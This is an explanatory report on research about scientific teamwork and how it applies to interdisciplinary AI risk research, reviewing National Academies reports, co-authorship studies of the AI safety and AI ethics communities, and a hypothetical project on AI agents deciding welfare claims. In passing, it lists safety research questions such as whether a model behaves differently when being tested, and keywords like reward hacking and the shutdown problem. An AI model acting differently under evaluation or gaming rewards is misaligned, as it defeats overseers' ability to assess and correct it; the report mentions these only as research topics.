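# Lessons from the Science of Team Science for Interdisciplinary AI Risk Research

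## What the science of team science studies and how strong its evidence is

The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), written by a committee of 13 specialists, defines team science as research that two or more people do together while depending on one another's work. This includes two economists who build a dataset and write a paper from it together, as well as the hundreds of physicists who run a particle detector. It excludes people who share a workplace but don't depend on one another's work.

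The science of team science studies how research teams form, how their members combine what they know, and what helps or hinders them. Its scholars come from psychology, sociology, organisational research, communication and philosophy. Older fields also study science, including the history and philosophy of science and scientometrics, which counts papers and citations, but in the committee's account they have rarely made collaboration their main subject. Team science scholars treat collaboration as a skill that people can learn. They distinguish taskwork (designing an experiment, collecting data, running the statistics) from teamwork (explaining a complicated idea to a colleague, coordinating, knowing who on the team knows what). Doctoral programmes teach taskwork thoroughly but often leave students to pick up teamwork on their own.

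### How the field began

The field began with questions from research funders. In the early 2000s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research, launched the Research Teams of the Future initiative. *Building your research team* reports that the initiative funded interdisciplinary consortia, partly to bring social and behavioural scientists into biomedical work. In 2006 the NIH added the Clinical and Translational Science Awards, which fund shared infrastructure so that several disciplines can carry findings from the laboratory towards patients. *Is team science valued in the academic promotions process?* reports that more than 60 medical research institutions hold these awards. The National Cancer Institute, which is part of the NIH, also ran large tobacco research centres with cross-disciplinary staff.

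Administrators wanted to know whether funding large teams worked better than the older practice of giving smaller grants to individual investigators. *The Science of Team Science* (Hall, Vogel and colleagues, 2018) dates the field's launch to a 2006 NIH conference. Before then, according to the paper, agencies gathered eminent scientists and collected anecdotes about what had worked for them.

Because of this origin, the organisations that fund team science have also paid for much of the research on whether it works. The National Cancer Institute, for example, helped fund that 2018 review and employed three of its seven authors. This is a reason to check whether a study had a comparison group, though not a reason to discard the findings.

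### AI safety, AI ethics and structural AI risk

Teamwork is hard in AI risk research because the people who understand AI systems and the people who understand the institutions around them usually trained in different faculties. Here, technical researchers are people who trained mainly in computer science, mathematics or engineering and who study AI systems. Social researchers are people who trained in the social sciences, law, philosophy or the humanities and who study how AI affects people and institutions. The split is crude, and some people hold degrees on both sides.

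AI safety is the research community that focuses on loss of control and catastrophic harm. Its members ask, for instance, whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, whether anyone can interpret its internal computations, and whether it would help someone make a weapon.

The AI ethics community focuses on fairness, accountability and present-day harm. It typically studies problems such as a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men, or a benefits system whose decisions nobody can appeal. People come to both AI ethics and AI safety from different kinds of training, and there are computer scientists in the first and philosophers in the second.

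Structural AI risk, which people in either community may study, is harm that arises when AI changes incentives, institutions or the distribution of power, without any single system failing. For example, five companies might each cut a month from their safety testing for fear that the other four will. Every model would work as its makers intended and nobody would break a rule, yet the public would get less thoroughly tested systems. An economist could explain why the companies cut testing, but only someone who runs the tests could say what the missing month would have caught.

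### Multidisciplinary, interdisciplinary and transdisciplinary work

The field has three terms for how closely researchers from different disciplines work together. The terms differ in the degree of integration, which is how far one discipline's concepts or findings change the way another does its work. AI-assisted fraud can illustrate all three.

In multidisciplinary work, each discipline keeps its own methods and theories. Members may work in parallel or in sequence and meet now and then to exchange results. A group studying AI-assisted fraud would be multidisciplinary if its computer scientists measured how often models agree to write scam messages, its criminologists interviewed victims, and both published their results as independent chapters of one volume.

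Interdisciplinary work combines concepts and methods, which can lead each group to do something it would not have done alone. Suppose the criminologists' interviews show that successful fraudsters spend weeks winning a victim's trust before they mention money. The computer scientists then see that a test built on single messages misses most of the danger, and they replace it with one that runs over a long simulated conversation. The criminologists start coding their interviews by the stages at which a model could have helped.

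Transdisciplinary work also builds a framework that belongs to none of the original disciplines, often with people from outside research. The fraud group would bring in bank investigators and victims' advocates. Together they might develop a new account of fraud as a chain from the first request to a model to the final payment, with measures for each link that a bank, a court and an AI developer could all use. The background appendix to the National Academies report describes such work as suited to problems where knowledge is uncertain, the problem itself is open to interpretation and the stakes for those affected are high. Much of AI risk fits that description, though a good fit is not evidence that such a team will succeed.

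People outside the field use the three words almost interchangeably, and the committee warned that this makes funding calls unclear and confuses the teams that answer them. A funder who asks for transdisciplinary work may receive a set of separate chapters. When a proposal uses one of the words, it helps to check whose methods will change.

### What the National Academies concluded in 2015 and 2025

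The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private non-profit bodies that advise the US government, and their committees have reviewed the field twice. The first review, *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015), came from the National Research Council, then the Academies' research arm. The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, requested it, and the publisher Elsevier contributed money. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University chaired the committee (COSSA, *NRC Report Offers Guidance on Team Science*).

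Cooke's committee listed seven features that make team science hard:

- a varied membership
- the need to integrate knowledge deeply
- large size
- goals that clash with those of neighbouring teams
- a membership that changes as the project moves on
- distance between sites
- tasks that depend heavily on one another

A team may need any of these to reach its goal, but each adds to the work of managing the team. A project that brings together lawyers and machine-learning engineers has at least the first two from the start.

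The committee was fairly confident about remedies. It saw decades of strong research showing that conflict, shared understanding of goals, and other processes inside a team are related to how well the team performs. It named team composition, training, and leadership as the things to work on. In its nine recommendations, it also called on universities to put in writing how they credit individuals for joint work, and on funders to ask applicants how they plan to collaborate as well as what they plan to study.

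Most of that strong research, however, was on soldiers, sales staff, factory and product teams, and professional sports teams. The committee said it assumed the results would carry over to scientists, because teams elsewhere face similar difficulties and earlier findings had already carried over from one field to another, for example from aircrews to hospital staff. The assumption is reasonable, but the committee did not test it.

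Ten years later, 17 NIH institutes and centres and the W. M. Keck Foundation asked for a new assessment, and the second committee was more cautious. In the summary of its National Academies report, the committee wrote that the science of team science "is not yet well developed" and remains underfunded, and that much of the research behind current advice comes from the general study of teams, not from studies of science teams. The 2015 committee had assumed that such findings transfer to science teams, but the new committee said that science teams have unique features that may limit the transfer. Hall and colleagues had named some of those features, noting that scientific collaborators are often also competitors and that universities reward people individually.

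The 2025 National Academies committee still recommended practices for every stage of a project, including team charters and regular debriefs. It said these practices "offer the potential to improve" a team's performance if the team adapts them to its own circumstances. It also cautioned that not every practice will suit every team and that research on best practice for science teams is at an early stage. In its closing chapter, the committee described much of the support for these practices as "anecdotal or correlational".

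The evidence has improved little in a decade, despite interest in the subject. People had downloaded the 2015 report more than 31,000 times by the summer of 2024, and the National Science Foundation now cites it in a call for graduate training programmes. One reason is funding. The National Academies committee found that sponsors pay for science teams and for research on teams in companies and the military, but hardly anyone pays for research on science teams. Such research is also difficult because a proper study has to recruit the whole team and follow it for a long time, while scientists are busy, belong to several teams at once and sometimes distrust surveys and interviews as methods. Meanwhile, training courses have multiplied, ranging from one-hour sessions to full semesters, but some of their organisers never evaluate them.

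### Four grades of evidence

Nearly all the findings about teams come from four kinds of study. The sections that follow give the grade of evidence for each finding, because a finding can be stated with the same confidence whichever kind of study it comes from.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to receive a programme or not, then compare the two groups. Chance evens out the other differences between people, on average, so a gap that appears afterwards is probably due to the programme. Such trials are rare in this field. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention to enhance collaboration* (Hawk, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) reports one with 95 early-career scholars from the Clinical and Translational Science Awards network. One group went to a five-day residential "Innovation Lab", where facilitators pushed participants to form new teams across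 disciplines and draft a research proposal together. The other group carried on as usual at home.

The results were mixed. Lab participants reported submitting more grant proposals over the following year than the control group did. Their co-author networks, which the researchers counted from publication records through 21 months, grew no more than those of the control group. Scores on readiness to collaborate were near the top of the scale in both groups, which left little room for improvement. This is unsurprising, because the organisers had picked applicants partly for openness to novelty and trust in new colleagues. The increase in proposals was the only positive result, and it was a secondary outcome that participants reported themselves. The researchers also counted 40 people who gave no figure as having submitted nothing, so if the control group answered less often, that alone would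 widen the gap. Even a well-run trial of this kind gives evidence only about the programme, people and outcome it studied. An increase in proposals among volunteers after a week away does not show whether an existing team would do better science.

In a **matched comparison**, researchers don't assign groups to conditions. They compare a group that already works in a certain way with another that is similar in the respects they can measure. The National Research Council committee described one study that compared the productivity of scientists at the tobacco centres with that of NIH grantees who studied the same topics in smaller teams. Matching by topic and funder removes two rival explanations, but it doesn't remove the qualities that won the centres their grants, such as senior staff and good connections. A matched comparison can therefore make a causal claim plausible, but unmeasured differences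 could still explain the result.

**Large correlational studies** collect records of hundreds or many thousands of papers or grants and look for team traits associated with success, usually measured by citations. They are the field's main type of study. Hall and colleagues screened 3,743 articles, kept the 109 that met their criteria, and found that more than three quarters of these used existing data and 62 per cent used publication records. Studies on this scale can reveal patterns that no single project could show, such as the tendency of papers with a moderate mix of disciplines to have more impact than narrow or very broad ones.

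Studies based on publication data cannot show whether mixed teams produce better research or whether strong researchers attract collaborators from other fields. They also miss most failed collaborations, because a team that falls apart before publishing leaves no paper to count. In AI risk research, a mixed team's main achievement may be getting a company to change how it tests a model, which publication data would not record.

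Claims in the literature are often stronger than these designs support. Hall and colleagues say there is overwhelming evidence that boundary-crossing teams do better, and the opening chapter of the 2025 report cites them when it calls such teams "particularly effective". Both statements rest largely on correlations.

In a **case study**, researchers examine one team or a handful in depth, through interviews, documents or direct observation. A good case study can show step by step how something happened, prove that it is possible, and reveal difficulties nobody would have thought to measure. It cannot show how common it is, or what would have happened to the team without the practice its members credit for the result. Selection bias is also a problem, since people prefer to write up projects they are proud of. Hall and colleagues excluded purely qualitative studies from their review, whereas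 the 2025 committee relied on case studies for many of its recommended practices.

A grade describes how well a study supports its own conclusion, not how well that conclusion applies elsewhere, so a finding from teams outside science is also labelled as such. This distinction matters most for training. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support team training in general, but the introduction to *Implementing TeamMAPPS* acknowledges that the evaluation of training for science teams is still incomplete. A randomised trial with surgical teams is excellent evidence about those teams and a good reason to try the same training in a project that joins lawyers and machine-learning engineers, but it is a weak basis for predicting how much the training will help there.

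Weak measurement affects all four grades. The review *Measuring quality and outcomes of research collaborations* found 89 measures of what collaborations produce, but only 16 had any figure for reliability, which is whether repeated measurement gives the same answer. Many simply counted products, and publications seldom explained what qualified as a product. Measures of how well members work together were better tested, with 35 of 44 having both reliability figures and some statistical check that they measure what they claim to.

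## How far apart technical and social AI risk researchers are now

Three recent studies use publication records to measure how separate researchers on AI's risks and social effects are from one another. All three are large correlational studies, and they miss any collaboration that produced no paper. They can show roughly how wide a gap is, but not what harm it does or whether some groups do better apart. Their headline figures of 83.1%, 95.4% and 3.8% do not measure the same gap, because each team drew the dividing line in a different place.

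### Who writes papers with whom

To study co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for two lists of keywords. The safety list included "reward hacking", "shutdown problem" and "existential risk", and the ethics list included "algorithmic bias", "facial recognition" and "labor rights". In a test, the safety search wrongly accepted 41% of the papers it should have rejected, and the ethics search wrongly accepted 56%. So they had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each remaining paper was mainly about safety, mainly about ethics, or neither, which left 6,442 papers. Two people checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other.

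Their main measure is homophily, which here means the share of links in a network that join two members of the same community. For example, a network might have four AI safety researchers and four AI ethics researchers, with a link between any two who have written a paper together. The safety researchers have all written with one another, which makes six links. The ethics researchers have four links among themselves. One safety researcher has also written with two ethics researchers, which adds two links between the communities. Ten of the twelve links stay inside a community, so homophily is 10/12, or 83%.

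The real figure is almost the same, at 83.1%. Whether that is high depends on what chance would produce. Dana's network has 28 possible pairs, of which 12 are inside a community, so about 43% of randomly placed links would fall inside a community. The chance figure rises when one community is much larger than the other, reaching 68% if one has 80% of the researchers. A homophily of 83.1% is therefore striking if the two communities are about the same size and less so if they aren't.

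Removing Dana, who has more co-authors than anyone else, also removes her five links. The remaining seven are all within a community, so homophily rises to 100%. When Roytburg and Miller deleted the best-connected authors from the real network, homophily rose to 90.7%. They also built a network of papers, in which a shared author links two papers. Deleting the best-connected papers raised the homophily of safety research by 15% and barely changed that of ethics research, so safety's contact with ethics seems to depend on a small number of papers by prolific authors.

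According to the abstract, 5% of papers also account for more than 85% of the links between the two communities. The closest match in the body of the paper is a table that covers authors instead of papers and measures their share of shortest paths. A shortest path is the shortest chain of co-authors between two people. In the small network, every chain between the two communities runs through Dana. In the real network, the best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and the best-connected 1% are on 58.0%.

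Most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write with a great many others, and has little to do with safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the paths, only 1.7 points less than in reality. Roytburg and Miller also describe the bridges as unusually fragile, because connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in random versions of it when the best-connected authors are removed. Their table doesn't support this for the top 5%. After 200 removals, that group's share of the paths has fallen to 50.8% in the real network, 47.5% with shuffled labels and 18.3% in a version with rewired links.

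A smaller exercise supports the same conclusion. In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students mapped the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers and asked readers to help check the data. They found that even within the AI safety community, a few researchers with several affiliations hold the network together, and many of them had moved between universities and companies.

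The separation between researchers is also less stark than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. If the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, the figure for mixed pairs would be 21.5%, so there is a real barrier between the groups. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five links, which makes a random ethics researcher slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Part of the apparent divide therefore comes from ethics researchers being scattered among themselves.

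Dependence on a few people matters to anyone planning a project, whatever its cause. A team that relies on one person to connect its technical and social researchers loses that connection when she takes another job.

### Whether papers address the other field

Two communities can write separately and still read each other's work closely. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), posted in March and since revised, examines how papers in each community treat the other's ideas. It covers 3,555 papers, roughly half from each community. The safety papers came partly from a list of 35 laboratories and institutes, including Anthropic, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute.

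A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score reflects how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, priorities and arguments. The integration score reflects how far the paper brings the concerns and methods of both fields into one frame. (This is narrower than integration between disciplines, since it concerns two research communities that each contain several disciplines.) Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, and 3 and 4 as high. An even number of points leaves no middle value for the model to fall back on when it is unsure. Low or high on each scale gives four modes of engagement:

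| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What a paper in this mode does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | Works inside its own field and at most mentions the other in passing | about 3,370 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | Puts both fields' concerns in one frame without discussing the other field's positions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | Takes on the other field's positions and connects both fields' concerns in a shared problem, method or proposal | 59 |
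| Radical confrontation | high | low | Argues against the other field's framing and takes little or nothing from it | 32 |

A typical critical bridging paper asks an ethical question about a method from safety research. For example, it might ask whose preferences should count when a model is trained to predict which answers people prefer. In a typical confrontational paper, an ethics researcher responds to fears about loss of control by pointing out that many deployed systems barely work. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%) and less likely to be bridging papers (1.19% against 2.14%).

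Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 95.4% figure rests on a stricter definition of engagement than it might suggest. They instructed the model not to count a shared topic as engagement. A safety paper that borrows a fairness metric, or an ethics paper that studies how companies align their models, scores 1 unless it discusses the other field as a field. Most disengaged papers are narrow technical or empirical work whose authors had no particular reason to do that. The same figure for two neighbouring fields that cooperate well would be a useful comparison, since most labour economics papers presumably don't discuss the positions of sociologists either.

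A simpler count, which is harder to dispute, supports the same point. Of the ethics papers, 75% never refer to the safety field, and 60% of the safety papers never refer to ethics. Most references to the other field are passing mentions.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's grading by scoring 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had called disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own score when the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher values give some indication of whether the model's reasons were sensible, but they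 are not an independent check on its grading, because the humans had by then seen its answers.

The counts for the smallest categories are the least reliable. If the model had misclassified just 2% of the disengaged papers, about 67 papers would be in the wrong category, more than the 59 counted as critical bridging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer strand that tries to bring social science into safety research, because they found it unclear what the term covers. This is a defensible way to keep the two corpora distinct, but it removes some of the papers most likely to be bridges. Critical bridging can safely be called rare, but the exact count is unreliable.

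The topics missing from the critical bridging papers matter more for mixed teams than the totals do. None of the 59 papers deals with robustness, the work of making models hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, although 20% of the disengaged papers do. Almost all the other engineering topics are missing too. The papers that connect the fields discuss values and governance, while core technical safety research continues much as before.

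There is some sign that the gap is narrowing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the texts of safety and ethics papers year by year and found that the two sets had become more alike, with safety papers moving towards the average ethics paper. They warn that AI writing tools, which make everybody's prose more similar, may account for some of the recent change.

### Which teams write about society

Neither of those studies sorted people by discipline. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, did. They collected 101,919 papers that researchers had posted between 2014 and 2024 on arXiv, the online repository where computer scientists share their work, in four subject areas: AI, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society. For every author they looked up earlier publications and sorted these into computer science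 and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, or social sciences and humanities. An author with at least 90% of earlier papers in one group got that label alone, and everyone else got two labels. Teams then fell into four types:

- computer scientists and engineers only
- teams with a social scientist or humanist, but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine
- teams with a natural scientist or medical researcher, but nobody from the social sciences or humanities
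- teams with all three, which they call fully interdisciplinary

Two research assistants labelled about 1,000 sentences as societal or not, and Markus and colleagues trained a classifier on the result. A sentence counted as societal if it raised an ethical value, such as privacy, or a public issue, such as misinformation. They ran the classifier over the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of the whole collection, as far as they could extract them. (The extraction was patchy, and 86% of the papers ended up without an abstract.)

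Teams with a social scientist or humanist devoted an average of 20.9% of their sentences to society, compared with 7.8% for teams of computer scientists. A societal question was central to 35% of the mixed teams' papers and 8% of the computer scientists' papers. Once Markus and colleagues controlled for year, subject area, team size and length, the difference in sentences shrank from about 13 percentage points to 5.6. Much of the raw difference therefore reflects when and in which subject areas such teams publish, and perhaps how large they are.

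More surprisingly, a growing share of the writing about AI's effects on society comes from teams made up only of computer scientists. These teams supplied 49.0% of the societal sentences in the collection in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. Over the same period, the share from teams with a social scientist or humanist fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

One sentence in the paper seems to contradict this. Markus and colleagues write that the share of interdisciplinary teams has held steady at about 75%, but that percentage almost certainly describes teams of computer scientists alone, with mixed teams making up about a quarter. According to the caption of the figure they cite, computer-science-only teams are the majority in every year, and the sentence counts support the caption. In papers by computer-science-only teams, 7.8% of sentences are societal, compared with at least 12.5% in papers by mixed teams. If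 75% of teams were mixed and papers were of similar length, computer-science-only teams could supply at most about 17% of the societal sentences, far below the reported 49% to 71%. If 75% of teams were computer-science-only, they would supply roughly 53% to 65%, which fits.

The 3.8% excludes fully interdisciplinary teams. A paper by a political scientist and a computer scientist counts towards it, but adding a doctor as an author would exclude the paper. The two types of team that include natural scientists or medical researchers supplied about 25% of societal sentences in both years, and some of those teams also had social researchers. The share from teams with any social scientist or humanist was therefore between 25.7% and 51.0% in 2014, and between 3.8% and 28.8% in 2024. These ranges barely overlap, so the share very probably fell, but the fall may be smaller than the drop from 25.7%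 to 3.8%. The number of such sentences may not have fallen at all, because the total number of societal sentences grew.

The definition of societal is broad. Under the annotators' instructions, even a brief mention is enough, such as the use of political tweets as data, and medical imaging is one of the most common topics in the results. A computer vision team that writes "this could help doctors detect cancer earlier" adds to the societal output of computer science, so the results don't show that computer scientists have taken over the work of social scientists.

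Markus and colleagues suggest three reasons for the shift. Conferences now ask authors for statements on the social impact of their work. The field has moved from basic methods towards applications, especially since the arrival of large language models. A hybrid community of computational social scientists has also grown, and many of its members publish in computer science and would be classified as computer scientists. To the extent that this last reason is right, some of the social scientists who seem to be missing have been counted as computer scientists.

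### Why these are different gaps

The split between AI safety and AI ethics differs from the split between technical and social researchers. A computer scientist who removes gender bias from a hiring model and one who stops a chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions may have taken the same courses and use the same software, but Roytburg and Miller would put the first in ethics and the second in safety. A lawyer and an engineer who audit a benefits algorithm together are doing the interdisciplinary work this report is about, but because both are writing an ethics paper, their collaboration counts as a link within one community and can raise homophily.

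The corpus makes this worse because it is drawn mostly from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, where technical researchers publish. Only 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, about a fifth, come from the two conferences that specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI, and none come from social science journals or law reviews. The author network also includes only people with at least two papers in the corpus. It therefore omits a sociologist who co-writes one conference paper and publishes everything else in sociology journals, though she is a better example of a bridge between the fields than most of the people who remain. Even among those who remain, 51% count as mixed, neither purely safety nor purely ethics. That is hard to reconcile with two separate communities, and it is a reason to read the 83.1% figure as describing collaborations rather than people.

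Structural AI risk fits the categories especially badly. Roytburg and Miller's keyword list for safety includes "race to the bottom", but their instructions to the language model list AI governance under ethics. A study of companies that cut their testing because they expect rivals to do the same could be classified as either safety or ethics, depending on the wording of its abstract.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this problem. They note that both fields are interdisciplinary but draw on different mixes of disciplines, and they ask whether some of the tension between safety and ethics comes from habits inherited from those disciplines rather than from disagreement about values. Their data can't answer the question because they labelled papers by field, not by each author's training. Their corpus also lacks online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the safety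 community argues, so it may miss both links and disputes between the two fields.

Markus and colleagues use suitable labels for this purpose, but their collection covers AI research in general. A fall in the share of societal sentences from mixed teams could therefore come from medical imaging and hate-speech detection rather than from work on loss of control or on racing between companies. Their labels also follow what people have published, not what they trained in, so a philosopher who has spent ten years at an AI company writing machine-learning papers counts as a computer scientist.

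A more direct measure would combine the two approaches by taking AI risk papers from journals and policy institutes as well as conferences, labelling each author by discipline as Markus and colleagues did, and counting how many papers have both technical and social researchers among their authors. None of the three studies provides this count. It still wouldn't show whether the social researcher on a mixed paper changed the experiments or only wrote the paragraph on ethical implications. To learn that, someone would have to read the papers or ask the people who wrote them.

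## Deciding whether a question needs a mixed team

The shortage of mixed teams matters only for questions that one discipline can't answer alone. A computer scientist doesn't need a sociologist to measure how often a model invents court cases, and an economist doesn't need an engineer to estimate how many clerical jobs a region has lost. Mixed teams also have drawbacks, some of which researchers have measured, so it makes sense to ask what a question requires before recruiting anyone.

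### A project on AI agents and welfare

Suppose six researchers have four years to find out whether giving welfare decisions to AI agents weakens citizens' power to contest those decisions. Each agent is a language model that, on its own, reads a claim, checks it against tax and housing records, asks for missing documents, and grants or refuses the benefit. A citizen contests a decision by asking for reasons, sending new evidence or appealing to a tribunal.

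Agents might make decisions harder to contest, because the reason in a refusal letter may have little to do with what caused the refusal, and no caseworker remembers the file. They might also make decisions easier to contest, because a clear letter that arrives within a day and names the missing document is better than a form letter that arrives after six weeks. If agents do weaken people's power to contest decisions, the harm would be structural, since the state could gain power over the people who depend on it even if every decision followed the rules.

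Three of the six are technical researchers: two computer scientists who test AI agents and a software engineer. The other three are social researchers: a lawyer who specialises in welfare appeals, a sociologist who interviews claimants and caseworkers, and a political scientist who works with government statistics.

### What mixing costs

The first drawback is the need for coordination. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects produced more new knowledge and tools and trained more students when the investigators divided up responsibility for tasks and shared what they knew. Projects with more universities did less of this coordination and achieved less. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through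 a third, indicated that too little coordination explained why projects with more universities did worse.

This large study is correlational, so the cause could run the other way. Investigators may stop meeting because their project is going badly. Harder problems may also draw in more universities. The result concerns universities, not disciplines, so the welfare project could avoid much of this difficulty if one university employed all six people.

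Size adds to the difficulty. *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (Cummings and others, 2013) compared the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects began and five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each extra member added less when the group spanned more disciplines or institutions. To illustrate with invented numbers, a sixth person might raise a single-discipline group's output from 20 papers to 23, but a mixed group's only from 20 to 21. The finding is a reason to keep a mixed team small, but it is also correlational, and it doesn't show that a mixed team of six does worse than six computer scientists would.

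The third cost falls on individual researchers, who publish less. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, the draft of a paper that appeared in 2017, examined 854 scientists and about 32,000 of their articles. All of the scientists belonged to research centres that the National Science Foundation had set up with industry. To score how interdisciplinary an article was, Leahey and colleagues sorted its references into 244 subject categories and calculated

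score = 1 − Σ s<sub>ij</sub> p<sub>i</sub> p<sub>j</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of references in category i, and s<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of categories i and j, which depends on how often other papers cite both. The sum covers every pair of categories, including each category paired with itself, whose similarity is 1. Suppose half of an article's references are to law and half to computer science, and the similarity between the two is 0.1. The score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.025 + 0.025), or 0.45. If the article drew equally on two branches of engineering with a similarity of 0.8, the score would be 0.10. An article that cites a single category scores 0.

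*The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) summarises the published version of a study in which scientists whose interdisciplinarity score was 0.10 higher published 9.6% fewer papers over their careers. That difference in score is modest, since the sample averaged 0.62 and articles in *Science* and *Nature* averaged 0.71.

Leahey and colleagues also compared each scientist's output across years and found that people published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary. This rules out fixed differences between people, such as talent, as the explanation, but not things that change from year to year. For example, someone who starts on a new topic may read widely and publish little for a while, whatever the topic is.

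The distance between the fields seems to matter more than their number. Leahey and colleagues found that scientists who cited more subject categories published more. Scientists who wrote separate papers in different disciplines were also more productive. The loss in productivity appeared only when a single paper combined distant fields, as a paper on welfare law and the testing of AI agents would. This loss was smaller among people who had written together before.

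The loss seems more likely to come from the work itself being slower than from the journals' review process. For 711 articles in two journals, Leahey and colleagues found no link between how interdisciplinary an article was and how long it spent under review. That is a weak test, because the two journals had similar average interdisciplinarity scores (0.59 and 0.64) and had accepted all the articles. In a survey covering 68 of these articles, researchers on the more interdisciplinary ones described communication as less clear and more difficult, though with so few articles the differences fell just short of statistical significance.

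The score depends on what a paper cites, not on who wrote it, so a philosopher who writes alone but cites a lot of computer science would score highly. The study therefore measures the drawbacks of combining fields, which one person can do without a team, rather than the drawbacks of working in a mixed team.

Learning the other field alone also takes a lot of time and effort. Leahey and David McBee interviewed 18 tenured humanities scholars who had won fellowships to train in a second discipline. 89% described extra mental effort, and 78% said the work took more time. A historian who had studied theology said she still wouldn't publish in a theology journal. Another fellow couldn't teach himself the material quickly enough after a potential mentor turned him away. These scholars had chosen to retrain and had a year's funding, so a welfare lawyer learning agent testing in her spare time would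 probably find it harder.

### What mixing gains

The papers that do come out are cited more. In the published version of the study, an interdisciplinarity score 0.10 higher was associated with 6.2% more citations. In the 2015 draft, a scientist at the 80th percentile for interdisciplinarity has 24 papers and 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations for one at the 20th.

The 44 extra citations don't account for the citations a scientist loses by publishing fewer papers. When Leahey and colleagues included this indirect effect, the overall effect on citations became slightly negative. Citation counts were also more spread out for interdisciplinary work. Among 647 scientists with at least two papers of each type, the standard deviation was 30.4 for the more interdisciplinary papers and 24.2 for the others. A funder with a large portfolio can accept more failures in exchange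 for more successes, but that is harder for a doctoral student with one thesis to write.

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined how 17.9 million papers from every scientific field combined earlier work. Papers that drew mainly on very conventional combinations and added a few unusual ones were twice as likely as others to be highly cited. If the pattern holds for the welfare project, its best paper might be a fairly conventional study of administrative law with one unusual element, such as an experiment on AI agents, rather than an even blend of six literatures.

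Uzzi and colleagues also found that teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add an unusual combination to familiar material. But they compared teams with individuals, not mixed teams with teams from one discipline, so five chemists would count as a team. The correlation between unusual combinations and citations also doesn't show that the combinations caused the citations.

A funder can't tell from these averages whether the lawyer and the computer scientists in the welfare project need to be on the same team. That depends on whether either side could finish its part without the other.

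### How the tasks depend on one another

The sociologist James Thompson, in his book *Organizations in Action* (1967), distinguished three kinds of dependence between parts of an organisation.

In pooled dependence, each part contributes to the whole but the parts don't need to deal with one another. For example, two branches of a bank can each operate without the other, though both suffer if the bank fails. Common rules are enough to coordinate them.

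In sequential dependence, one part's output is the next part's input, as when one factory makes engines and another installs them in cars. Coordinating the parts takes a schedule and an agreed specification.

In reciprocal dependence, each part uses the other's output. An airline's maintenance crews supply the flight crews with working aircraft, and the flight crews return aircraft that need maintenance. No plan can settle everything in advance, so the two sides have to keep adjusting to each other. Thompson regarded this as the kind of dependence that takes the most effort to coordinate, and argued that organisations therefore place reciprocally dependent people close together first.

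Thompson's scheme is a theory about organisations, not a finding about research teams, but it gives a way to decide where a mixed team is worth the difficulties it brings. It also fits the first recommendation of the 2015 review, reprinted in the National Academies report, that leaders assembling a team should analyse the project's tasks to identify the knowledge and skills it requires.

Six people working for four years provide 288 person-months. The welfare project might divide them like this:

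| Task | Who does it | Dependence | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the appeal rights that several countries give claimants | Lawyer | Pooled | 12 |
| Count appeals, and successful appeals, before and after agencies automated decisions | Political scientist | Pooled | 24 |
| Interview claimants and caseworkers about how people challenge refusals | Sociologist | Pooled | 24 |
| Build a simulated welfare office, using the lawyer's summary of the rules, where agents decide invented claims | Software engineer and computer scientists | Sequential | 60 |
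| Judge whether the agents' refusal letters meet the legal duty to give reasons | Lawyer | Sequential | 12 |
| Define what makes a decision contestable and test whether the agents' decisions are | Both computer scientists, engineer, lawyer, sociologist | Reciprocal | 84 |
| Redesign the appeal process and try it out with claimants | All six | Reciprocal | 72 |

The pooled tasks don't justify a mixed team. The political scientist can count appeals in her own department, and the lawyer can compare statutes in hers. They only need to agree on which countries and benefits to cover, so that their results can go into one report.

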